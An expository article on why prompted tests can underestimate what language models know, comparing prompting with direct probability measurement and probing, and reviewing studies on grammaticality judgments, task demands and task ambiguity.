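# Why prompting may underestimate what a language model knows: interpreting the task and meeting the output format

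## What a prompted test requires of a model

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developers train a neural network on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal settings, called weights, until its predictions are good. The weights come to hold a great deal of information about the world as well as about language, but not in a form people can read, so the usual way to find out what a model knows is to ask it. In a prompted test, an examiner writes a question or an instruction (the prompt), the model generates a reply, and a person or another program marks the reply right or wrong. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, described prompting as a dominant way of evaluating what models know about language, and it is just as common in tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and reasoning.

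A low score on a prompted test can mean that the model lacks the knowledge, misinterpreted the question, or answered in a form that the marking program did not accept. Here, a model "knows" a fact if its weights hold the information and some reasonable procedure can extract it. This definition implies nothing about consciousness.

### Tokens and probabilities

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary that may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The word "strawberry", for instance, may reach a model as "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as individual letters. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that if a model has no direct access to the individual letters, a failure at a spelling task is closer to a limit of eyesight than to a limit of thought.

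Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next, which together form the next-token distribution. After "The chemical symbol W stands for", a model might put 0.85 on "tungsten", 0.05 on "the", and spread the rest thinly over many thousands of other tokens (the numbers are invented). To generate a reply, software picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

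The formal definition, as Wiegmann, Wolska and colleagues (2024), in *Text Models*, give it, looks different: a language model is a probability distribution over all sequences of tokens. The two descriptions come to the same thing, because next-token probabilities multiply up to the probability of a whole string:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". Products of many small numbers soon become unmanageable, so researchers work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

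log P(w₁, …, wₙ) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

A string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 give 0.01, or −1.6 − 0.7 − 2.3 = −4.6 in natural logarithms. Every further token adds another negative term, so long strings tend to score lower whatever their merits. One remedy is to average the log probabilities over the tokens, as Hu and Frank (2024) did in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* when comparing answers such as "$10.00" and "$1.50". Another is to compare a minimal pair, two sentences alike except for the feature under test, such as "The dogs are asleep" and "The dogs is asleep". If the model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, it has learned something about agreement. Reading probabilities in this way is called direct measurement,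 and it doesn't require asking the model a question.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal states, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the network processes a text. Researchers use it to recover some piece of information from those numbers, such as whether a statement is true. Direct measurement and probing both need access that companies often withhold. Hu and Levy note that OpenAI removed the option of obtaining arbitrary token probabilities from one of its models two days before their paper was accepted. Outside researchers may be able to study such a model only through prompts.

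A base model has had only the training described so far, in predicting the next token. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that its developers have trained further to follow requests and answer questions. The chat products that most people use are instruction-tuned. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a base model may be unable to reply in the format a test requires and still show the relevant ability in the probabilities it gives to alternative completions.

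### One question, four steps

Suppose the prompt is: "Which chemical element has the symbol W? Reply with the name only." The answer key holds the single word "tungsten".

The model first has to interpret the instruction as the examiner meant it. A base model treats the prompt as the start of a document, and a second quiz question would be a plausible continuation. An instruction-tuned model nearly always treats the prompt as a request for an answer, though it can still misinterpret what kind of answer is required.

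The model then has to find the answer. Its weights must encode the link between W and tungsten, and this prompt must lead it to rank tungsten above alternatives such as titanium.

The answer must next take the required form. "Tungsten, whose older name is wolfram" contains the right element and breaks the instruction.

Scoring comes last and happens outside the model. If the expected answer is "tungsten", a program that requires an exact match will reject "wolfram", another name for the same element, while one that only searches the reply for "tungsten" will accept "certainly not tungsten".

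Hu and Frank similarly say that a model given a word-prediction prompt must interpret the question, access its own prediction and produce that prediction after the prompt. The scorer must then find an answer in the reply, which is not always possible. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) counted how many replies contained an answer that could be scored. For three Qwen models, 398 of 450 replies on a mathematics test did, compared with all 450 on a test called ARC. An accuracy figure for the mathematics test would therefore count the other 52 replies as wrong answers. Some of those 52 may come from problems that the models could not solve anyway, so they can't all be assumed to be cases of masked knowledge.

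*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a program checked models' proofs line by line and repaired small slips as it went. Two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, needed very few repairs because their formatting was often so poor that the checker stopped at the first step and never reached the slips.

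Psychologists use the term "task demand" for a difficulty that a test adds but that is not part of the ability it is meant to measure. Removing a task demand is different from making the test easier. Hu and Frank use arithmetic as an example. Larger numbers make a sum harder, which is a fair part of testing arithmetic, whereas putting the sum in a story about apples changes the task demands but not the arithmetic.

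The line between an extraneous demand and the ability being tested is not always clear. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that a feature of a test counts as an extraneous demand only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability in question. They then discuss a dispute over the second condition. Language models did well at letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but did worse when two other researchers, Lewis and Mitchell, shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. The team behind the original puzzles replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which models did badly without a tool, and that counting is not analogy. Whether that reply succeeds depends on what one takes analogical reasoning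 to include, which test scores cannot settle.

### What a wrong reply proves

The case against reading every wrong reply as ignorance is short enough to write out.

1. Lucky guesses aside, a reply earns its mark only if the model reads the instruction as intended, finds the answer and puts it in the required form, and the scorer then recognises it.
2. A model can know the answer and still go wrong at the reading or the form, or meet a scorer that does not recognise what it wrote.
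3. This reply earned no mark.
4. So at least one of the four steps failed, and it does not follow that the model lacked the knowledge.

The argument is valid, and its premises are hard to dispute, but a missing mark shows only that at least one of the four steps failed. Concluding that the model does not know the answer requires an extra premise, that every other step succeeded. Sometimes that premise is easy to establish. If the model has just answered ninety-nine questions in the same quiz, all in the correct format, a failure on the hundredth should not be attributed to the format.

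The argument also doesn't show that the knowledge is there. A model whose training text never mentioned tungsten would fail this question too. *Deflating Deflationism* rightly holds that we can still have reason to credit a system with a capacity after it fails, provided that some plausible explanation accounts for the failure better than a lack of the capacity does. The format counts as such an explanation only once someone changes it and the model gives the answer, since otherwise any failure could be explained away.

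Millière and Rathkopf use the term auxiliary oversight for the mistake of assuming that failure on a test of some ability always shows that the ability is missing. They suspect that it comes from a respectable wish not to credit machines with human capacities on thin evidence. People more readily accept that success on a test can also mislead. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts how GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, did well on stories testing whether a reader can track another person's false belief, but did much worse after small changes to the stories. Its correct answers were therefore weaker evidence of the ability than they had first seemed.

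### Two models with the same score

Two models can get the same score on a test even when one knows many more of the answers. In an invented example, model A knows 90% of the answers, interprets the instruction correctly 80% of the time and meets the format 75% of the time. Model B knows only 60% of the answers but manages each of the other two steps 95% of the time. Suppose that the scorer makes no mistakes, that neither model gets marks by guessing, and that the steps are independent, so that a model is as likely to misread a question it knows as one it doesn't. Then A scores 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 54%, and B scores 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 54%.

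| Per 100 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 54 | 54 |
| Wrong, though the model knew the answer | 36 | 6 |
| Wrong, and the model did not know | 10 | 40 |

For a randomly chosen wrong reply from A, the chance that A knew the answer is 36 in 46, or 78%. For B it is 6 in 46, or about 13%. Before the reply, the chances were 90% and 60%, so in both cases the failure is some evidence of ignorance. The strength of that evidence depends on how reliable the other steps are, which the score doesn't measure. A better prompt or a more forgiving format could raise A's score to at most 90% and B's to at most 60%.

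Guessing breaks the tie between A and B. If the test has four options and each model picks one at random whenever it understands the instruction and can meet the format but does not know the answer, A's score rises to 0.60 × (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.25) = 55.5% and B's rises to 0.9025 × (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25), about 63%. B now ranks higher although it knows less, because it has more answers to guess and more often understands the instruction and meets the format. About one in seven of B's correct answers is a lucky guess, so the first premise of the argument needs its exception for guesses.

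Independence is the weakest of the assumptions. A long, obscurely worded question may be both harder to read and harder to answer, so that the failures occur on the same questions. A would lose 10, 20 and 25 points and score 45% if its failures all fell on different questions, but it would score 75% if they overlapped as much as possible. The same calculation for B gives a range of 50% to 60%. Knowing all three success rates exactly is therefore not enough to work out A's score with any precision.

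### Competence and performance

The distinction between knowledge and its use long predates language models. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in practice. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan because speakers have limited memory and get distracted. Chomsky also argued that a grammar should describe what speakers know rather than what they say they know, since their reports may be mistaken.

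Whether the distinction between competence and performance applies to a machine is debatable. The linguist Roni Katzir rejected it in 2023, arguing that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence. In Hu and Levy's reconstruction of his argument, people can correct a mistake if they get more time, but a model always computes the same distribution from the same text, so more time doesn't help it. The claim about time now looks weak, because models often do much better when they generate intermediate text before a final answer. Millière and Rathkopf cite work in which allowing more of this text raised scores on hard mathematics and science questions. Hu and Levy propose treating the probabilities a model assigns to strings as its competence, and its responses to prompts as its performance. In their experiments, measuring the probabilities directly usually worked as well as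 prompting or better.

Developmental psychologists apply the distinction to children, who also fail tests for reasons other than ignorance. In the standard false-belief test, one person hides an object and leaves, and another person moves it. The child must say where the first person will look for it. Children usually fail until they are about four. Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon (2016), in *Two-and-a-half-year-olds succeed at a traditional false-belief task*, made two changes. In their story, Emma's brother takes her apple away, so that no known location competes for the child's attention. Before the real question ("Where will Emma look for her apple?"), the children practised on two easy ones, such as pointing to the apple rather than a banana when asked where Emma's apple was. Of 32 toddlers, 25 pointed to the right container. With only one practice question, 19 of 32 did, which is no better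 than chance. When the brother instead moved the apple to the other container, only 7 of 32 answered correctly, even with both practice questions.

Setoh and colleagues attribute the pattern to the task's total load. A child may have enough skill for each part of the task and still fail when the parts have to be done together. If anything similar holds for language models, the multiplication in the two-model example will be misleading, because making one step easier would also make the others more reliable.

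Critics have offered a simpler explanation of the toddlers' success: the practice questions may have led the children to point to the last place where the apple had been, which in this story is the right answer. *Continuity in false belief understanding from 33 to 52 months of age* (Sodian, Kaltefleiter and colleagues, 2024) reports that an independent study of German children replicated the result. Scott, one of the original researchers, later extended it with colleagues to beliefs about what an object is, where pointing to the last location would not help. Sodian and colleagues also followed 75 children for a year and a half. Success on the easier test at 33 months was associated with success on one standard false-belief test at 52 months, even after controlling for language and self-control, but not with success on a second one. These findings are reasonably good evidence of real early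 understanding, but they do not prove it.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued for taking the same care with machines. His main cases come from image recognition. One network confidently labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but it had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When researchers made people choose from such lists, they chose the machine's label more often than chance would predict, so the answer format explains part of why the label seemed strange.

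A fairer test can also confirm that a subject lacks an ability. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, but that may be only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised one among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Firestone found a parallel in nine image-recognition networks of the time, which stayed at or near chance when they had to judge whether two simple shapes were the same. People and machines both answered by choosing between the same two labels. People learned one such problem from six examples, while the best network made no progress with a million. Firestone found no task demand that could explain the failure and concluded that those networks lacked the ability.

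## Asking about a sentence compared with reading its probability

Grammar is useful for comparing prompting with direct measurement, because a model that has learned a grammatical rule should predict words that fit it. English verbs agree with their subjects, so the right verb after "The keys to the cabinet" is "are", even though the nearest noun is singular. An experimenter can give a model those five words and read the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word, or put the same words inside a question that ends "What word is most likely to come next?" and read the two probabilities after the question.

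The example comes from Hu and Levy. The second version is a metalinguistic prompt, which asks for a judgment about a piece of language. A model that handled it perfectly would give the same probabilities in both versions, since the question asks only for what the model already computes after the bare words. Training doesn't guarantee this. After the question, a model may put most of its probability on "The", as the start of "The most likely word is", and may give "is" more of the remaining probability than "are". It would then fail the prompted test even though it reliably writes "are" in ordinary text about keys.

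### Hu and Levy's experiments

Hu and Levy compared the two methods on six models. Three were Flan-T5 models from Google, with 80 million, 780 million and 3 billion parameters (weights, whose number is a rough measure of a model's size). The other three came from OpenAI: text-curie-001, of the GPT-3 generation, and text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, of the GPT-3.5 generation. They could not include ChatGPT or GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for its chat models.

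| Task | Material | Direct measurement | Question in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items | Probability of the true last word | Which word comes next? |
| Word comparison | 395 pairs, such as "The archer released the arrow/interview" | Probability of each last word | Which of these two words is likelier? |
| Sentence judgment | 735 minimal pairs, such as "Every child has/have studied" | Probability of each whole sentence | Is this one sentence good English? |
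| Sentence comparison | The same 735 pairs | The same | Which of these two sentences is better English? |

The news items dated from March 2023, after the models' training, so no model could have memorised them. The 735 pairs came from two standard collections of grammatical contrasts, 345 from SyntaxGym and 390 from BLiMP.

Each task had three prompts, none with worked examples. One was a short question. Another was an instruction that began by telling the model it was a helpful writing assistant. The third was a longer question that introduced the sentence before asking about it, which put the most text between the sentence and the model's answer.

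For word prediction, the score was the log probability of the true last word. In the two comparison tasks, a model was right if it gave the better option the higher probability, and guessing would score 50%. For the yes-or-no prompts, Hu and Levy averaged the share of good sentences for which "Yes" was more probable than "No" and the share of bad sentences for which "No" was more probable than "Yes". This way, a model that always prefers "Yes" scores only 50%, because it is right about every good sentence and wrong about every bad one.

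They also read the answers to the prompts as probabilities, comparing "Yes" with "No" or "1" with "2" instead of having the model write a reply, so rambling could not lower its score. The model still had to attach its judgment to a label, but otherwise the experiment measures how much worse the model performs when it is asked a question, and provides little evidence about how much formatting an answer hurts performance.

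Direct measurement nearly always did as well as the prompts or better. Among the exceptions, the smallest Flan-T5 model predicted last words best after the instruction, and the largest did fairly well after the longer question, as did the two davinci models in the word comparison. Some of the advantage of direct measurement in the sentence-judgment task came from the design, because the direct method compared two sentences while the prompt showed only one. When the prompt showed both, accuracy rose for every model that had been above chance, but direct measurement still generally did better.

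Hu and Levy also checked whether the methods agreed item by item. For each pair, they took the difference in log probability between the right and wrong answers, which shows how strongly a method favoured the right one, and correlated those differences across methods. (For word prediction they used the log probability of the true word.) The methods agreed closely for some combinations of task and prompt. Agreement was weaker for tasks less like word prediction and for prompts less like the bare sentence. We would expect this pattern if answering questions about language is a separate skill, which a model can have more or less of regardless of how good its grammar is.

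A small follow-up in Mandarin found the opposite. When text-davinci-003 compared Chinese sentences, direct measurement scored about 0.6 and the prompts about 0.8. Hu and Levy suggest that a model built mainly for English does poorly on a Chinese sentence without context, and that the Chinese wording of the prompts supplied some context. If so, direct measurement also has task demands, because a lone sentence is an unusual text and a model may need a few words of the language before its predictions stabilize.

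The study is limited because it tried only three wordings, gave no examples in the prompts, and used models that are now several generations old. But a few clear cases are enough to support its main claim, that failing a metalinguistic prompt is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the rule. These cases do not show how often current models fail such prompts despite having the rule. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found that prompting did much better than string probabilities in some larger models. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports better results from prompting for nearly every model it tested on inferences such as taking "some" to mean "not all". Hu and Levy did not want researchers to give up prompting, because some questions, such as which of two sentences is more plausible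 but less well formed, have no obvious translation into probabilities.

### The dispute over GPT-3.5's grammar

In the same year, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) used a metalinguistic prompt to argue that language models had not learned grammar. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, they tested text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT on 80 English sentences between November 2022 and February 2023. The sentences covered eight constructions, and half of the sentences were grammatical. They gave each model every sentence ten times, after the question "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?"

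Of the 2,400 replies, 57.2% were correct. About three quarters of all replies were "yes", and for text-davinci-003 the figure was 89.1%. That model was almost perfect on grammatical sentences but wrong about most ungrammatical ones, as would be expected if it tended to agree. None of the three models beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. The models also changed their answers when asked about the same sentence again. Eighty human participants, who pressed one key for correct and another for incorrect, did far better on the ungrammatical sentences and were more consistent.

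Dentella and colleagues anticipated the objection that the models had not understood the task. They replied that chat systems issue a warning when they cannot complete a request, and no warnings had appeared. This is weak, since a model can misread a question without showing any sign of it. Their stronger reply was that if critics can blame every failure on the test, the claim that models have human-like grammar becomes impossible to refute, because critics can declare any test that people pass unsuitable for machines. Researchers can address this worry by removing the task demand suspected of causing the failure and testing again.

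Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, did this in two ways. They first replaced the question with a comparison of probabilities. For each of the 80 sentences, they wrote a partner that differed only in the grammatical feature under test, then checked which of the two had the higher probability. The davinci models preferred the grammatical sentence in all or nearly all pairs for every construction except centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another that sits inside a third. Human participants had scored only 47.1% on that construction.

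The more probable a sentence was under a model relative to its partner, the more people had accepted it. Acceptance correlated with relative surprisal, where surprisal is the negative log of probability, at −0.74 for text-davinci-002 and −0.67 for text-davinci-003. Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key, which marks sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical even though 43% of participants accepted them. Some of the human "errors" may be differences between speakers.

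They then asked the models the question as people had seen it, with the instruction to reply C for correct or N for not correct. The bias towards "yes" disappeared for every model except text-davinci-002. When graded with the original answer key, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the human participants, while both davinci models stayed near chance.

Text-davinci-003 is the most informative case. With the new wording, it no longer leaned towards "yes" but still could not sort the sentences when asked. Its probabilities, however, ranked nearly all the pairs correctly. Bias in the answers therefore explains only part of its failure. The rest could be due to the difficulty of the question, or to ranking two matched sentences being easier than judging one.

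Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, argued for the second possibility. People can say that a sentence is ungrammatical without seeing a better version of it, so replacing single judgments with comparisons changes the ability being tested. If surprisal revealed grammaticality, a threshold should separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. The best threshold they found in the new data classified 60% of the sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003, almost exactly the accuracy of the original prompted test.

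They had two further complaints. The first was that less than half of the material in the retest came from the original study, which was partly unavoidable because every sentence needed a partner. The second was about how the prompted replies were scored. One model had written "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", and the retest counted this as a correct answer of C. This complaint is fair, since the model may not have given an answer at all. It applies to the comparison between GPT-4 and people but not to the minimal pairs, where no model wrote a reply.

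The original team later asked a stronger model the same open question. *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2025) reports that the September 2023 version of ChatGPT-4 judged 80% of sentences correctly across four difficult constructions, compared with 76% for people. It got 93.5% of the grammatical sentences right, scored above chance on the ungrammatical ones, and did not show the earlier bias. It changed its answer between repetitions slightly more often than people did (12.5% compared with 9.6%). The sentences had been online since the first study, so the model may have been trained on them.

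A language model can therefore answer the question, and the low scores of 2023 were due to the particular models tested. But the improvement does not show why the earlier models failed. ChatGPT-4 might know more grammar than they did, or it might understand the question better, and nobody outside OpenAI could check which without its token probabilities.

Dentella and colleagues also object to direct measurement on principle. They argue that probabilities are numbers that researchers interpret, and that reading them is not a language task. They are right about the reading, but the probabilities determine what the model writes, and writing is language behaviour. If a model gives "are" a probability of 0.9 after "The keys to the cabinet", sampling from its distribution will produce "are" about nine times in ten.

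### Knowing what is plausible

The same contrast appears when every sentence is grammatical and the test is of knowledge about the world. In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) used pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". In other pairs they swapped the participants, which made the sentence either impossible ("The laptop bought the teacher") or merely unusual ("The boy tutored the nanny"). They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral, Falcon and MPT.

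The models assigned a higher probability to the plausible sentence in 93% to 97% of the impossible swaps and in 91% to 93% of the award-and-battle pairs. The swaps between two people were harder, at 71% to 82%. The same models were then given four prompts, worded much like the instructions that human judges had received. Falcon and MPT performed at chance on all of them. Anyone who relied on those prompts would have concluded that Falcon could not tell that a teacher buying a laptop is more plausible than the reverse.

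Mistral's results on the swaps between two people show how much depends on the prompt:

| Method | Chance | Mistral, base | Mistral, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| String probability | 50% | 82% | 73% |
| Choose the more plausible of two sentences | 50% | 63% | 84% |
| Yes or no, after a definition of plausibility | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Rate each sentence from 1 to 7 | 50% | 46% | 61% |
| Yes or no, without a definition | 25% | 14% | 46% |

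(In the last row a model had to be right about both members of a pair, which is why chance is lower.)

The output format was probably not the main problem. For the rating prompt, Kauf and colleagues restricted the model to valid numbers, and letting it write freely produced similar results. For the other prompts, they compared the probabilities of the permitted answers, as Hu and Levy had done.

Measuring string probabilities directly can also underestimate what a model knows, if knowledge includes whatever a reasonable procedure can extract. The instruction-tuned Mistral model scored 84% when asked to choose between two sentences, but only 73% when its string probabilities were compared. Further training had lowered the string-probability score from 82%, yet the tuned model could still draw most of the distinctions when prompted. Direct measurement was the safer choice across these six models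 because it worked on all of them, though it was not the best method for every model.

### Katzir's objection

If Katzir is right that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, all of these comparisons are irrelevant, because a wrong answer to a prompt would reveal a gap in that competence.

Hu and Levy can accept that a model always computes the same distribution from the same text. They answer that a model may hold the relevant information in its distribution over strings and still fail to access it when prompted. "The keys to the cabinet" and a question containing those words are different texts, so the model computes a different distribution for each, and both are its behaviour. If "are" is more probable than "is" in the first but not in the second, we can't tell from the principle that behaviour is competence which of the two shows whether the model has learned agreement.

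They add that errors under a prompt sometimes disappear when the prompt includes worked examples. These examples supply new information without changing the model's weights, but two or three of them can hardly teach a model how English agreement works. More likely, they show what sort of answer is wanted, and the model had already learned the grammar.

That answers Katzir, but it gives less support to Hu and Levy's own proposal to treat string probability as a model's competence, and the exceptions count against that proposal. If string probability were competence, prompting could beat it only by luck, yet prompting does better for text-davinci-003 in Mandarin, for the tuned Mistral model and for some of the models of 2026. String probability looks more like another kind of performance, usually with fewer demands. Pasternak similarly proposes that the two methods test separate and equally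 real sides of a model's ability, loosely like producing language and understanding it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) even asked models directly, with prompts such as "Which sentence are you, as a large language model, more likely to produce?" Pasternak takes its results to suggest that models may draw on different knowledge when they judge sentences and when they generate them.

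Katzir also objects to direct measurement itself, because a language model's probabilities reflect how likely a sentence is, which is different from whether it is grammatical. If models do not distinguish between the two, a higher probability for the grammatical sentence shows only that it is more likely.

### Why probability is not grammaticality

Chomsky argued in 1957 that a sentence can be grammatical but very improbable, using the example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Nobody had any reason to say it, but English speakers recognise that it is grammatical and that the same words in reverse order are not. Conversely, a common remark with a small grammatical error may be far more probable than a grammatical sentence on an obscure subject.

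Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, turned this into a small theory of where text comes from. A writer has a message m in mind and usually expresses it grammatically, but sometimes makes an error. The probability of a string s adds up all the ways in which it could have arisen:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

The sum runs over all messages and over both values of g, which is 1 when the writer follows the grammar and 0 when there is an error. To make this manageable, the theory assumes that each message has exactly one grammatical sentence, that errors are rare, and that they are about equally common whatever the message. Let ε be the chance of an error. For a grammatical sentence s and a partner s′ that contains one error, the sum then reduces to approximately

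P(s) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(m)

P(s′) ≈ ε × A × P(m)

Here A is a number, treated as the same for all pairs, that reflects how many different errors were possible and how probable the neighbouring messages are. Dividing one line by the other gives

P(s) / P(s′) ≈ (1 − ε) / (ε × A)

The two sentences in a minimal pair convey the same message, so the difference in their probabilities comes from the error. Comparing them therefore provides evidence about grammar, even though neither probability does so alone.

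The cancellation depends on the two sentences carrying the same message. "Cordelia went to the store herself" is grammatical and "He went to the store herself" is not, but "he" is a much more common way to begin a sentence than "Cordelia". A model that gives the second sentence the higher probability may still have learned how "herself" works. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people mostly write about one moon.

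The same reasoning explains why a threshold fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an error makes a sentence a thousand times less probable. A common message might have a probability of 10⁻⁸ in its correct form and 10⁻¹¹ with an error, and a rare message 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻¹⁷. The correct form of each message is more probable than its faulty form. But the faulty form of the common message is a thousand times more probable than the correct form of the rare one, so any threshold misclassifies at least one of the four sentences. A model with these probabilities would still write the correct form of either message about a thousand times as often as the faulty form, so a model can write almost flawless English and fail the threshold test.

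Hu and colleagues tested the theory on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, generally more weakly when their meanings differed more. This correlation would not be expected if grammaticality alone decided probability, because all ungrammatical sentences would then have about the same, very low probability. The difference in models' log probabilities also tended to be larger when people saw a larger difference in acceptability between the two sentences.

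For unpaired sentences, they estimated how often a randomly chosen grammatical sentence would score higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1. They tried raw log probability and four adjusted scores, some of which corrected for length or rare words. None exceeded 0.75. On ordinary minimal pairs, the models were right about 80% of the time.

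So even a model that has learned the grammar should produce the threshold result that Leivada and colleagues reported, and the result is not evidence that the model hasn't learned it. It does show that string probability is the wrong measure of the kind of judgment people make about a single sentence. Hu and colleagues reply that a fair test has to suit the system being tested, and that nobody should measure a squirrel's intelligence with a Rubik's cube. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether models have anything like a single-sentence judgment.

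### Looking for grammaticality inside the model

A probe can look for one without either a question or a comparison. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested 25 base models, ranging from 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They ran each sentence through a model and treated its internal state at the final punctuation mark as a point in space. They then averaged the points for grammatical sentences, averaged those for ungrammatical ones, and took the difference:

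θ = μ₁ − μ₀

The probe classifies a new sentence x as grammatical if θ · x is greater than zero, which means that its point lies on the positive side of a flat boundary. Li and Kim first centred the points so that zero would be a sensible place for the boundary. They deliberately chose a simple probe because a more powerful classifier might learn the distinction from the training examples, whereas this one can only detect a difference that already lies along a single direction.

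They fitted the probe on sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested it on BLiMP, which has 67 sets of sentences, each built around one type of contrast. The probe passed a set if it did significantly better than probes fitted with shuffled labels, and by at least five percentage points. It passed 9 sets (13.4%) on the smallest model, 63 (94.0%) on the best, Qwen3-14B, and at least 27 on every other model.

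Grammatical sentences tend to be more probable, so the probe might have been detecting probability instead of grammaticality. Li and Kim tested this by fitting probes on grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth of the material and ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. A probe that relied on probability should then have done much worse on new sentences, but the largest fall in any model's average accuracy was 3.19 percentage points. This is the best evidence against Katzir's second objection, because it shows that the models internally distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences even when the ungrammatical ones are more probable.

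Another check tested probes word by word. In "These dogs likes to jump", the error first appears at "likes". Probes fitted on the word just before an error did not detect it, but probes fitted on the error itself often did. Some grammar probes also picked up differences in plausibility or factual truth, so the signal was not purely grammatical. This happened in only 11.2% of tests on average, compared with 55.9% when Li and Kim applied a probe fitted on one grammatical contrast to another. Removing the shared part of the signal barely changed how well the probes detected grammaticality.

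*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reached a similar conclusion using cruder errors, made by inserting, deleting or shuffling words in ordinary text. Its results suggest that models' internal states may encode a notion of grammaticality distinct from string probability.

Li and Kim also had the probe rank minimal pairs, to compare it with string probability on equal terms. In small models the probe did much worse, by up to 13.4 percentage points. The gap closed as models grew, and in the most favourable case the probe was 6.9 points ahead. These figures are averages, and results varied considerably between contrasts. Some contrasts showed up better in the internal states of nearly every model, and others in the probabilities. Li and Kim conclude that string probability alone may also underestimate what a model has learned about grammar.

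The probes are far less accurate than a competent speaker. When classifying English sentences one at a time, they averaged 66.6% accuracy across five of the strongest models. A more elaborate probe, or a different layer of the network, might do better. Li and Kim also do not know how a model places a sentence on one side of the boundary. They read the internal states without changing them, so their results do not show that models rely on this distinction when they write.

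## How a model works out what task it has been set

An instruction can leave open what it is asking for. Suppose the prompt is "Which sentence is better?", followed by these two:

A. Spiders are creatures which are in possession of six legs.

B. Spiders has eight legs.

Sentence A is grammatical but false, while sentence B is true but contains an agreement error. The right answer therefore depends on whether the question is about grammar or truth. An editor who likes a plain style would probably choose B as well. If the examiner meant grammar, a model that answers "B" is marked wrong. It may not know that "spiders" takes "have", or it may know this and have answered a question about truth. Minimal pairs limit the problem because both sentences say the same thing, so truth can't be the reason for choosing one over the other.

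### When the instruction leaves the task open

In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) use the term "task ambiguity" for cases where more than one task fits the instructions and examples. This differs from an ambiguous sentence within a clear task, such as deciding whose phone is meant in "The nurse handed the doctor her phone".

One test used sentences with two features each. "The duck is in the canyon", for instance, mentions an animal and an outdoor place. The model had to label sentences X or Y after seeing two labelled examples that fitted either feature equally well, so only the instruction could show which feature determined the label. When the instruction didn't name the category, people and many of the models scored about 50%. When it did, people were perfect on five of the six tasks, and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003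 came close. The other models did poorly, including the 175-billion-parameter base model davinci.

People still scored 100% on one task when the instruction didn't name the category. The relevant feature was negation ("may not be in the film studio"), which people apparently notice by default and the models did not. An examiner can therefore leave out something that every human participant fills in without being told, and the human results won't show that the instruction was incomplete.

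A clear instruction doesn't guarantee that a model does the right task either. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, gave models pairs of sentences and scored them on entailment, or judging whether the second sentence follows from the first. T0++, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion parameters, scored 78% when asked "Are we justified in saying" the second sentence, and also 78% when asked "Is that grammatically correct?" All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have scored 52.7% on entailment. T0++ was evidently judging entailment in both cases.

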